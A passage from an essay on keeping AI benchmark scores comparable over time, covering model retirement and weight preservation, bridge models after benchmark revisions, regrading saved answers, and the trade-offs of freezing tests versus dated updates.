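Developers withdraw models because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. Anthropic acknowledges that withdrawal limits research comparing old models with new ones. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

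The promise means Anthropic could bring an old model back, but it gives evaluators no right to use one. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has said it is exploring ways to keep some retired models public. The commentary *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praised the promise as going beyond anything its author had seen from other AI companies, but said practical ways of preserving access were still missing.

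After a major benchmark revision, developers could reopen a few old models to evaluators for a week or two. This would be a cheaper form of access, since the models could link scores on the old and new versions without serving millions of users. Without such an arrangement, evaluators should run a model on the newest tests as soon as its developer announces a retirement date.

Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can keep a copy. But they have often trailed the best closed models, so a link that relies on them alone may be weakest at the top of the scale. The evaluator must also preserve the software that runs them, because a different host or setting can change the score.

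If a benchmark revision only corrects the answer key or removes faulty questions, an evaluator can regrade a model's saved answers. The evaluator needs to run the model again only if the revision adds or rewrites tasks. This is a good reason to keep full logs, as the International Network recommends, and not just the final scores.

### The case against strict rules

A benchmark only needs to stay frozen for one comparison. If its makers keep the old version running for a month or two after a revision, evaluators can finish their comparisons and test the bridge models. Longer freezes have drawbacks, because frozen tests go stale through saturation, leaks and uncorrected errors. Much of what people want from AI also keeps changing, and according to Smith, the NIST draft says that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are stable over time.

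Slow rounds are a more serious problem. According to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, MLPerf published version 6.0 on 1 April 2026 and version 6.1 on 16 September, 168 days later. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash within 106 days, so rounds every six months are too slow for ranking language models. Dated updates work better because evaluators can add a new competing model within weeks. A slower series could still be useful for measuring the pace of progress, which depends less on having the latest model.

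Companies can also optimise for a published procedure. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* found that software tuning had improved performance on existing hardware. Some of that tuning presumably helps customers too, but some may help only on the test. AI developers could likewise train models to suit the standard harness, or keep a model out of a rival's table by releasing it just after the table's cut-off date.

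Evaluators can publish the procedure while keeping the tasks secret. NIST began a programme in 2026 that tests volunteers' models on unseen data, though its first phase covers only three image-analysis tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. An independent reviewer should still be able to check the secret tasks for errors. Developers gain little by releasing a model just after the cut-off if the table lists it as untested and the evaluator has promised an update within 30 days.

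Cost is the hardest objection to answer, and the International Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Stating the date, benchmark version, harness and effort setting costs almost nothing, so there is no good reason to omit them. The evaluator should probably spend first on re-running the closest rival, since copied scores are least reliable when the gap is small, and then on running two bridge models after a revision. Testing a second setup can wait unless the claim is about the best each model can do.
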